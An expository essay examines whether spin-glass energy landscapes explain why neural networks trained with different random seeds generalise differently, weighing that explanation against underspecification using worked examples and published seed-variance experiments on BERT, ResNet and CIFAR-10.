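# Do spin-glass landscapes explain why networks trained on the same objective generalise differently?

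## The question and the argument behind it

Two neural networks can share an architecture, a training set, a loss function and a training algorithm, reach the same loss, and still give different answers on inputs outside the training set. Their training differs only in the seed, a number that fixes the random choices. One explanation borrows from the physics of spin glasses, magnetic materials that can freeze into an enormous number of arrangements with almost the same energy. On this view, training resembles the cooling of such a material, and the two networks behave differently because they have frozen into different arrangements.

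A network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the signals from the layer before it by a set of numbers, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Those multipliers are the weights. An engineer chooses the architecture (how many layers, how wide, which nonlinear functions), and training finds the weights. The loss measures the network's errors on the training set. Mézard (2023), in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, takes the sum of squared errors as his example:

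$$L_{\mathcal D}(w)=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\bigl(y^{\mu}-f(w,\xi^{\mu})\bigr)^2$$

Here $\xi^{\mu}$ is one of $P$ training inputs, $y^{\mu}$ is the correct output for it, and $f(w,\xi^{\mu})$ is the output of a network with weights $w$. At each step, gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, estimates these changes from a small batch of examples at a time, so each step is somewhat noisy. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples.

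A network generalises when it also does well on inputs outside its training set. Held-out data come from the same source as the training set and are typically a random portion that the engineer sets aside before training. Shifted data come from a source that differs in some specific way, such as photographs with added noise or scans from a different instrument. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks that differed only in their seeds and scored equally on held-out data could behave very differently on shifted data and in other stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that testing on ordinary held-out data does not check.

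Runs also disagree on held-out data, even when they are equally accurate. Suppose two networks each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly on 10% of the held-out inputs. Their disagreement can range from 0%, if they err on the same inputs, to 20%, if their errors don't overlap. AIhub's *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (2022) describes measuring this directly by training twice with different seeds and counting how often the predictions differ. It reports a disagreement rate close to the pair's average test error.

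*Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (Ma, 2026) illustrates the puzzle with a small task. Networks read a string of 11 bits and report, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In one setting, every network trained on the same 64 of the 2,048 possible strings, with the same architecture and optimiser but different initial weights and training noise. All of them learned the 64 strings without error. On the other strings they gave confident answers that varied from run to run and were no better than chance at the later positions. The rule gives exactly one right answer for every string, but with this architecture and optimiser, 64 examples do not determine which function a run learns.

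### Frustration, in three spins and in many

The first spin glasses were alloys such as gold with a few per cent of iron. Each iron atom has a spin, which acts as a small magnet and in the simplest models takes one of two values, +1 or −1. Parisi (2023), in *Nobel Lecture*, explains that the iron atoms sit at random positions in the gold, and that the sign of the interaction between two of them depends on the distance between them. Some pairs therefore have lower energy when their spins agree, and others when their spins are opposite. The strengths and signs of these interactions, called couplings, are random but stay fixed while the spins change. Physicists call this fixed randomness quenched disorder.

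Three spins are enough to produce a conflict. In Parisi's example, spins A and B have lower energy when they agree, B and C have lower energy when they agree, and A and C have lower energy when they are opposite. With couplings of equal strength the energy is

$$E=-s_As_B-s_Bs_C+s_As_C .$$

Satisfying all three couplings would give an energy of −3, but no configuration does so. The table lists the four configurations in which A is +1. Reversing all three spins in each gives the other four, with the same energies.

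| A | B | C | Energy | Couplings left unsatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | −1 | A–C |
| + | + | − | −1 | B–C |
| + | − | − | −1 | A–B |
| + | − | + | +3 | all three |

The lowest energy is therefore −1, and six of the eight configurations have it: +++, ++−, +−− and their reversals −−−, −−+, −++. Physicists call this condition frustration.

These six configurations form a ring. Reversing C turns +++ into ++−, reversing B then gives +−−, reversing A gives −−−, and three more single reversals lead back to the start, all without any rise in energy. Frustration in a system this small therefore produces many lowest-energy configurations but no barriers between them. The spin-glass explanation of learning requires both, so the barriers have to come from larger systems.

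The standard large system is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, in which every spin interacts with every other. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, write its energy for $N$ spins as

$$E_J(\mathbf s)=-\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_is_j,\qquad s_i\in\{+1,-1\},$$

where each coupling $J_{ij}$ is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. The variance shrinks with $N$ because each spin has $N-1$ partners; with this scaling their combined effect on one spin keeps a moderate size however large the system grows. Couplings are as often negative as positive, so half of all triples of spins are frustrated in the way that A, B and C are. The triples also share spins, and a reversal that relieves one can spoil many others.

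Mourrat (2025), in *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula*, describes the same problem in terms of people. An organiser must split $N$ individuals into two groups, keeping friends together and enemies apart, where $W_{ij}$ measures how much $i$ likes $j$. Mourrat maximises a welfare function where physicists minimise an energy, so the sign is reversed and the scaling looks different, but the best split corresponds to the lowest energy. Finding the best split is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in $N$.

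Below a certain temperature the spins of such a system stop wandering over all configurations and stay within a restricted group of them, a state. A metastable state is one that small changes cannot improve, though lower energies may exist elsewhere. A near-optimal state has an energy close to the lowest possible. The central prediction of the theory, in Parisi's account, is that a spin glass has many equilibrium states with the same large-scale properties and different microscopic arrangements. To detect them, a physicist compares replicas, independent copies of the system with identical couplings. The overlap of replicas $a$ and $b$ is

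$$q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i^{a}s_i^{b},$$

which equals 1 when the two agree on every spin, 0 when they agree on half, and −1 when they are exact opposites.

### From magnets to networks

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, match a network's loss to a physical system's energy, its weights to the spins or other moving variables, and its dataset to the numbers that define the energy function. They compare training to a quench, the sudden cooling of a hot, disordered material, because a run starts from random weights unrelated to the data and then moves towards lower loss. Ma completes the correspondence by treating runs on the same training set as replicas.

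| Spin glass | Learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Spins | Weights | Spins here are ±1, weights are real numbers |
| Couplings | Training set | The couplings are independent, real data have structure |
| Energy | Loss | The loss may reach zero |
| Quench | Training from random initial weights | The noise comes from batches of data, not from heat |
| Replicas | Runs with different seeds | Training need not reach equilibrium |
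| Overlap of spins | Overlap of weights or of predictions | Two networks can be far apart in one and close in the other |
| No counterpart | Prediction on a new input | |

Opus and Lu (2026) point out in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* that some papers use "replica" for samples from a physical model built on the weights of one trained network, and others for copies that branch off from a shared checkpoint partway through training. The puzzle about seeds instead concerns runs that are independent from the start but use the same training set. Differences between networks trained on different data are a separate matter, because a second training set corresponds to a second piece of alloy with its own couplings.

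Two of the loose matches raise more fundamental problems than the rest. One is frustration, which means that no configuration satisfies every coupling. An overparameterised network has enough parameters to fit every training example at once, so its training set is not frustrated in the way the three-spin triangle is. The analogy could still hold, because solutions can fall into isolated groups even when every constraint can be satisfied, but this isolation has to be shown for networks rather than assumed from the magnet.

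The empty cell in the last row matters even more for the question about generalisation. A Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model consists only of an energy defined by its couplings, so nothing in it corresponds to an input the system has yet to receive. A network's weights define a function that gives an output for every possible input, including those that were never part of the loss. Physicists use the same mathematics to study learning problems with held-out examples, but they add a rule that generates the right answers. A theorem about the energy landscape of a magnet can at most describe where training runs end up, and explaining how the trained networks behave on new inputs takes a further argument.

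### Four premises

Written out in full, the spin-glass explanation has four premises.

1. The loss has exponentially many near-optimal states, with barriers between them.
2. Separate runs end in separate states.
3. Separate states predict differently on new inputs.
4. This multiplicity of states is why the runs generalise differently.

"Exponentially many" in premise 1 means that the number of states grows like $e^{\Sigma N}$, where $N$ is the number of variables and $\Sigma$, the complexity, is greater than zero. Because this is a claim about how the count changes with size, no experiment on a network of one size can establish it. Ma accordingly calls the parity-learning runs "glass-like" at finite size without claiming a true glass phase. Premise 1 also requires barriers between the states. A loss barrier is the rise in loss along a path between two solutions, measured above the loss at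 its ends. A single low-loss path is enough to show that two networks belong to the same state, but a high ridge on the straight line between them proves little, since another route may go round it. If low-loss paths turned out to exist between typical pairs of trained networks, that would be strong evidence against premise 1. Baity-Jesi and colleagues describe one school which holds that the landscape is very rough but training reaches good minima without having to cross barriers, and another which holds that large networks have no poor minima that could trap a run.

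Every run might reach the same state even in a landscape with countless separate ones, because gradient descent does not sample states evenly. It starts from small random weights and follows the slope, so it may favour a rare, wide region that is easy to reach over many narrow ones that are hard to reach. Evidence that independent runs regularly finish within one connected region of low loss would count against premise 2. So would evidence that runs never settle and are still drifting across a flat, low-loss region when the engineer stops them, because a run's endpoint would then reflect the stopping time as much as any state.

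Premise 3 is false for some pairs of solutions, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Similarly, reversing every spin in the magnet leaves its energy unchanged. States that differ only by such a symmetry cannot explain any difference in behaviour, and a count that includes them overstates the variety that matters. Solutions can also differ in less trivial ways and still act alike. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe networks that perform equally well on a task but have dramatically different internal solutions, which may or may not lead to different outputs on new inputs. The relevant overlap for premise 3 is between the networks' predictions. The premise would fail if networks from separate states agreed on new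 inputs about as closely as networks from a single state.

The last premise is a causal claim, and it can be false even if the others are all true. An early reason for caution is that *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) applied spin-glass theory to the loss of a simplified network to explain why the many minima that large networks reach in repeated runs have nearly the same test error. Similar test error is compatible with the argument, since networks with equal error rates can still make errors on different inputs, but the theory then has to explain the differing predictions by something beyond the height of the minima.

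The more direct threat to premise 4 is that the variation between networks may have another cause. D'Amour and colleagues introduce the idea of many equally good solutions with a set of linear equations that has more unknowns than independent equations. The solutions form a single flat, connected space with no barriers and only one state, yet two solutions can give different answers to a question that the equations leave open. If trained networks vary for the same reason, they would vary with or without a glassy landscape. An experiment can therefore test premise 4. If the premise holds, two runs that end in the same state should agree on new inputs more closely than two runs that end in different states, and most of the variation between seeds should lie between states. If runs inside one connected region differed as much as runs in different states, the number of states would have no bearing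 on how the runs generalise.

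## How equal fit can leave predictions undetermined

The rival to premise 4, that the training data leave some answers open, is what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. They define it for a whole training procedure. Let examples $(X,Y)$ come from a source $P$, the training distribution. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its average loss on fresh examples from that source,

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim P}\bigl[\ell(f(X),Y)\bigr],$$

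where $\ell$ measures the error of a single prediction. The procedure picks $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$, such as all the functions that one architecture can compute, and the engineer checks its risk on held-out data. The procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar, near-optimal risk. These predictors form a set $\mathcal F^*$. The trouble starts when members of $\mathcal F^*$ behave differently on inputs from another source, because held-out data from $P$ cannot tell them apart.

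Networks can also fail on new inputs for a reason unrelated to seeds. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicts the label in such data, so the predictor with the lowest risk has to use it, and every run should show the same defect on unmarked skin. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, $\mathcal F^*$ may well contain a good predictor, but nothing in the procedure favours it, so some runs fail where others succeed. Underspecification is therefore identified by a spread between runs on a stress test, not by a low average score alone.

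Two older terms, Rashomon set and predictive multiplicity, are close in meaning to underspecification. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of a chosen reference model, regardless of whether training would reach them. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use predictive multiplicity to mean that near-optimal models give conflicting predictions on the training examples. They prove that if the best model has training error $\hat R$, a model whose training error is within $\varepsilon$ of that can contradict it on at most a fraction $2\hat R+\varepsilon$ of those examples. For networks that fit every training label, the bound is zero, so they can disagree only on other inputs. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad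 (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, also treat both older terms as concerning data from the same source as the training set, and define underspecification by differing predictions on data from outside that source.

### Two features that always agree

Two weights are enough to produce the effect. A model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. In every training example $x_1=x_2$, and the right answer is $y=x_1$. If $x$ is the common value of the two features, the prediction is $(w_1+w_2)x$ and the mean squared loss is

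$$L(w_1,w_2)=c\,(w_1+w_2-1)^2,$$

where $c$ is the average of $x^2$. Every pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ has zero loss, and also zero error on any amount of held-out data from the same source. The slope of the loss is the same in both directions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=2c\,(w_1+w_2-1).$$

Each step of gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to both weights. With a small enough step size, the sum $w_1+w_2$ converges to 1, while the difference $w_1-w_2$ never changes.

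| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | (0.2, −0.4) | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Difference, throughout training | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Final weights | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Prediction on (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction on (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The two runs have the same loss at every step from the start. The order of the examples doesn't affect where the runs end, because the gradient on any single batch also has two equal components. The seed therefore matters here only through the initial weights.

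This loss is convex, and its minima form the line $w_1+w_2=1$. It has one state, with no frustration and nowhere for training to get trapped. The straight path from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) stays on this line, so the loss barrier between the two solutions is zero, but the prediction on (1, 0) changes continuously from 0.8 to 0.2 along the path.

The same thing happens in any linear regression with more weights than independent constraints. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) notes that gradient descent leaves unchanged the part of the initial weights that has no effect on predictions for the training inputs. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that the stochastic version converges to the exact fit nearest its starting point. More data of the same kind would not determine the prediction at (1, 0), because the training inputs all lie on the line $x_1=x_2$ and (1, 0) does not.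 McCormick (2026), in *Position*, shows that data confined to a lower-dimensional part of the input space do not determine how a function from a rich class behaves elsewhere, unless the analyst adds constraints.

Such a constraint can make the runs agree on a wrong answer. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss, and gradient descent then reaches the same minimum from every start. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that for small $\lambda$ this minimum lies close to the exact fit with the smallest weights, which here is (0.5, 0.5). Both runs would predict about 0.5 on (1, 0), but if the intended rule is $y=x_1$, the right answer is 1. The procedure is no longer underspecified, since it returns only one predictor, but the Rashomon set has not shrunk. Averaging runs A and B also gives 0.5. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, compares the problem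 to causal questions that the data cannot settle, where averaging contradictory models rarely gives the right answer.

Something similar happens with real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, many of them highly correlated. D'Amour and colleagues sorted 4,054 variants associated with pressure inside the eye into 129 clusters. They built 1,000 linear models, each using one variant per cluster, and trained them all on data from the same 82,309 British people. The models had similar errors on other British people, but their errors varied far more on people outside that group. A model's rank among British people also poorly predicted its rank in the other group (the rank correlation was 0.135). The models differed in the arbitrary choice of variants rather than in the seed, but each was a linear regression with a ridge penalty, so its loss had a single minimum.

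The differences can also be much larger than the one between 0.8 and 0.2. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to simulated early case counts. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious, so the counts determine only that difference. The pairs $(\beta,D)$ that fit the counts form a continuous curve, and the starting value of $D$ determines where on the curve the fit ends. Two such fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

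### A network with a random first layer

To get closer to neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues analyse a model with one hidden layer,

$$f_W(x)=\theta^{\top}\sigma(Wx).$$

In a random-features model, the input $x$ has $d$ components, each of the $N$ rows of $W$ feeds one hidden unit, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $\theta$ combines the units into an output. The entries of $W$ are random and fixed, so training adjusts only $\theta$. The correct outputs follow a linear rule, $y=\beta_0^{\top}x$. When there are at least as many hidden units as training examples, some $\theta$ fits all the examples exactly. The analysis uses the smallest such $\theta$, which gradient descent finds when it starts at zero. Two predictors trained on the same data therefore differ only because their untrained first layers differ.

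The results become exact as $d$, $N$ and the number of examples grow in fixed proportion. Nearly every choice of $W$ then gives the same risk $R$. To compare two predictors, D'Amour and colleagues compute $S$, the mean squared difference between their outputs on fresh inputs from the training distribution. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the errors of the two predictors,

$$S=\mathbb E\bigl[(h_1-h_2)^2\bigr]=2R-2\,\mathbb E[h_1h_2].$$

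$S$ would be 0 if two networks made identical errors and $2R$ if their errors were uncorrelated. The ratio $S/R$ is not far from 2 over a wide range of network widths, so two networks with equal risk make almost uncorrelated errors.

A suitable shift in the inputs turns this hidden difference into a difference in risk. D'Amour and colleagues add one small fixed vector $x_0$ to every test input, chosen to harm the network with a particular first layer $W_0$. A network responds to a small shift roughly as a linear model would, with coefficients proportional to $W^{\top}\theta$, which differ from the true coefficients $\beta_0$. The vector $x_0$ points along the part of the error in these coefficients that is perpendicular to $\beta_0$, so the right answers stay the same while the targeted network's outputs all move by about the same amount. A network with an independent first layer has its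 errors in other directions, so the shift hardly affects it. In the cases D'Amour and colleagues plot, the targeted network's risk roughly triples, while the others' risk barely rises. Every network of this kind is vulnerable to some such shift, and its random first layer determines which.

Each fixed first layer $W$ defines its own loss, which is convex in $\theta$. Training changes only $\theta$, so it meets no barriers, and trapping cannot explain why these networks disagree. The example does not show what the loss would look like over $W$ and $\theta$ together.

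Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2022), in *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners*, extend the exact analysis to other convex losses, including those used for classification. Take the outputs of two networks on a fresh input, before rounding to a label. Each has variance $q_0$, and the two have covariance $q_1$. The networks then give opposite labels with probability

$$\frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{q_1}{q_0}\right).$$

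The ratio $q_1/q_0$ measures the overlap between two networks' predictions. At an overlap of 0.9, the networks disagree on about 14% of inputs. The calculated disagreement falls as the number of hidden units per training example grows, and for ridge regression the overlap reaches 1 in the limit of infinitely many units. Adding units therefore enlarges the set of exact fits but makes the predictions of different runs more similar.

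Trained neural networks show a similar mismatch. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks near the best accuracy than varying the order of the data did, but those networks disagreed more with each other. Disagreement depends on how widely training spreads the networks across the good solutions, which the number of good solutions does not determine.

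### Many solutions, many states and a rugged loss

Physicists who study random constraint problems count solutions and states separately. In one such problem, $k$-satisfiability, $N$ yes-or-no variables must obey a list of clauses, each forbidding one combination of values for $k$ of them. For $k=4$, Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues calculate in *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems* that the bulk of the solutions do not divide into separate clusters up to about 9.38 clauses per variable. Just above that threshold they split into about $e^{N\Sigma}$ clusters, and at about 9.93 the last solutions disappear. The clusters are separate in the sense that configurations close to a cluster's edge hold an exponentially small share of the solutions, so a random search that changes a few variables at a time takes exponentially long to get from one cluster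 to another.

Each cluster contains $e^{Ns}$ solutions, in notation adapted from *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (2008). If the clusters are of equal size, the total number of solutions is $e^{N(s+\Sigma)}$, where $\Sigma$ is the complexity. This number can be exponentially large even when $\Sigma$ is zero and premise 1 therefore fails.

Ruggedness is another separate property. Adding ripples to a bowl-shaped loss creates many local dips but can leave a single lowest point, while a smooth loss can have separate minima. For example, a model with one weight that predicts $w^2x$, trained on examples with $y=x$, has the loss $c(w^2-1)^2$, with minima at $w=1$ and $w=-1$ and a barrier of height $c$ between them. Both minima give the same prediction on every input, so this model's runs agree even though it has two states, unlike runs of the two-feature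 model, which disagree within a single state.

For premise 4 this means that disagreement between seeds, however large, is no evidence of separate states.

### What a glass would add

A supporter of the spin-glass explanation can fairly answer that a convex example shows only what is possible. Deep networks learn their features as well as the weights on them, and their losses are not convex. These losses also have flat directions, but they may have barriers too, and both could contribute to the differences between runs.

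Some experiments support this reply. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, built a deep version of the two-feature problem. They sorted small photographs into two classes and attached an extra channel that a linear rule could use to separate the classes. Two convolutional networks, the standard design for images, relied on either the photographs or the extra channel, with an abrupt switch between the two when the researchers changed the pattern in the extra channel. The two-weight model would have settled on a mixture. However, because the change in pattern triggered the switch and the results are averages over three seeds, they do not show that the seed determines which feature a network uses.

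*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) comes closer to supporting premise 4. It compares models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on one of three language tasks. Models that scored alike on tests for particular shortcuts had no loss barrier on the straight line between them, while models that generalised differently tended to have one. These are only straight-line barriers, but the two-feature model cannot produce this match between barriers and behaviour.

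A glass would have other observable effects. Barriers would make the differences between runs persist. In the two-feature model, even a weak ridge penalty eventually brings every run to the same point, but a weak penalty could not move a run across a high barrier. Predictions would also cluster. The two-feature model's prediction on (1, 0) is $(1+w_1-w_2)/2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the initial weights, so a smooth spread of initial weights gives a smooth spread of predictions. If runs instead fell into a few separate states, their predictions would cluster around a few patterns, with little in between.

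The most distinctive sign of a spin-glass landscape would be a hierarchy of similarities among trained networks. In the random-features model that Loureiro and colleagues solve, every pair of networks has the same overlap, so all pairs are equally similar. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model at low temperature, overlaps between replicas take a range of values, and the states cluster by similarity into groups within groups. Training on a convex loss from smoothly distributed random starts gives no reason to expect such nested groups.

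## How much trained networks differ from seed to seed

Any explanation of why runs differ, whether or not it involves spin glasses, has to account for how much they differ and on which inputs. Researchers measure this by training the same network many times with different random seeds. On data like the training set, most fully trained networks are almost equally accurate. On some kinds of unfamiliar input, their accuracy can differ by tens of percentage points. Some of these gaps shrink in larger models, while others grow.

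### One hundred fine-tunings of the same model

In a clear early example from language, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it in 100 separate runs. Each run trained the model further to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer on top of BERT.

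All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs. Two networks agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average, and on 72% of the pairs the networks were either all correct or all wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. For instance, a network might have learned to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. That shortcut fails when the sentences are "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the accuracy of the 100 networks on five kinds of pair where this shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50%.

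| Construction | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The large differences between seeds occur only in certain constructions. Every network failed on the passives, so the seed made almost no difference there. It also made little difference on the overlap pairs where the shortcut happens to give the right answer, because every network scored at least 93% on those overall.

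McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so which one a network ends up in is essentially arbitrary. This is close to the spin-glass explanation, though the two-feature model shows that differences in accuracy alone cannot support it. Later work on straight-line loss barriers provides more direct evidence. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), that work divided these same 100 networks into basins that match their success on the overlap pairs.

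### A protocol for other tasks

D'Amour and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general protocol. The experimenter trains a network repeatedly, changing only the seed or some equally arbitrary detail, and confirms that the held-out scores are nearly equal. The experimenter then runs stress tests on the networks and checks whether the stress-test scores vary widely, whether held-out scores predict that variation, and whether it reflects consistent differences between the networks.

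Their main vision case used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images. They stress-tested the networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, and on digitally corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photographs. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

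| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Across seeds, ResNet-50's accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about twice as much on ObjectNet. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its rank on the corrupted ones.

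D'Amour and colleagues trained a larger version of BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. On a task that involved working out which person a pronoun refers to, all 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how strongly each network's preferences correlated with the actual share of women in different occupations, which the grammar of the test sentences made irrelevant. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tended to have similar correlations, so the pretraining seed still mattered after fine-tuning. It also mattered in many stress tests for another task, which used pairs of sentences.

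In a third case, ten networks for classifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than on the test set as a whole. Some of that extra variation may be noise, because accuracy is measured less precisely on fewer images. When D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels, the shuffled groups often showed as much variation as the real one for a skin type with 437 images ($p=0.29$), but seldom did for another with 798 ($p=0.03$).

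### How much is luck on the test set

The same problem affects ordinary test scores. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. Every run answers 80 easy ones correctly, and on each of the 20 hard ones, half of the runs are right. Two quite different situations fit this description. The errors may be scattered, with each run in effect tossing a separate coin for each hard question, or they may be shared, with half of the runs getting every hard question right and the other half getting every one wrong.

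| | Scattered errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of individual runs | Mostly 86% to 94% | 80% or 100% |
| Standard deviation on this test | 2.2 points | 10 points |
| Standard deviation on unlimited questions of the same kind | 0 | 10 points |
| Average disagreement between two runs | 10% | 10% |

If the errors are scattered, every run would score 90% on an unlimited supply of such questions, so a high score on this test is luck. But if they are shared, half of the runs have learned something the others have not.

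In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) gives a formula that separates these cases. Let $n$ be the number of test examples, $\varepsilon_i$ the share of runs that get example $i$ wrong, and $V$ the variance, between runs, of the error rate on the test set. Then

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(V-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

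is an unbiased estimate of the variance on the underlying distribution. The subtracted term is the variance that independent errors would produce. In the example it equals $20\times 0.25/100^2=0.0005$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.2 points. With scattered errors, $V$ is also 0.0005 and the estimate is zero. With shared errors, $V$ is 0.01, so the estimate is about 0.0096, or a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Averaged over many such tests, the estimated variance would match the true standard deviation of 10.

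Jordan applied the formula to 60,000 runs of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the 10,000 test images, and the standard deviation was 0.149 points. If errors were independent across images, it would be 0.145. That leaves a standard deviation of 0.033 points in accuracy on the underlying distribution. Jordan also split the test images into two halves and found that the runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other. Choosing the best of many seeds by test score therefore selects almost entirely for luck.

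The amount of variation due to this luck is predictable. Among images that 30–40% of runs label "cat", roughly 30–40% are cats, a property called class-wise calibration. For a yes-or-no task with this property, Jordan proves that the variance due to luck is about the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. With a 10% error rate, accuracy should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.22 points on 10,000 examples and 2.2 points on 100. The formula closely matched the measured variation on 511 tasks that Jordan made by dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups.

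Even after long training, two CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds labelled about 5% of the test images differently. Given Jordan's result, most of the variation in quality on familiar data no longer needs explaining, but the disagreement over individual images still does.

If training runs fell into a few states, each with its own pattern of errors, the errors within a pattern would tend to occur together. Jordan checked all of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images. For only five pairs did the share of runs that got both images right differ by 2 percentage points or more from the share expected if errors were independent. This shows no sign of a small number of patterns on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Errors this scattered could come from either a great many states or a single broad region.

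The finding depends on full training, because networks trained for only four passes through the data had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points. Fine-tuning can also be an exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. He estimated a true standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, even though the test data were of the same kind as the training data. Other researchers had already reported that fine-tuning the larger model is unstable.

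### What remains on shifted data

Jordan next trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and estimated their true variation on several sets of photographs and drawings.

| Test set | Relation to training data | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Same source | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | New sample meant to match | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | Shifted | 0.179 points |
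| ImageNet-R | Shifted | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted | 0.257 points |

The seed therefore causes differences on shifted data even after the correction for luck, though most are modest. On sketches, about 50 runs would typically include two whose accuracies differ by more than one percentage point.

The same reasoning supports the largest of the earlier results. For a given average accuracy $p$, independent errors on $n$ examples can produce a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs, so for the pixelated versions this limit is about 0.18 points, far below the 2.4 that D'Amour and colleagues measured. Even if HANS had only 100 pairs with subject and object swapped, independent errors could account for no more than 3.9 of the 17 points. A separate check by D'Amour and colleagues is consistent with Jordan's result for ordinary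 photographs. The differences between their ResNet-50s on ImageNet were about what randomly distributed errors would give ($p$-value 0.20), but those on ObjectNet were larger ($p$-value 0.002).

There is little sign that any seed is good in general. In Jordan's data, accuracy on one test set explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on another for every pair except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images. For that pair it explained 14%. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found mostly weak correlations between language stress tests, apart from some pairs designed to test the same weakness. A run that does unusually well on pixelated images may therefore do no better than other runs on images changed in other ways.

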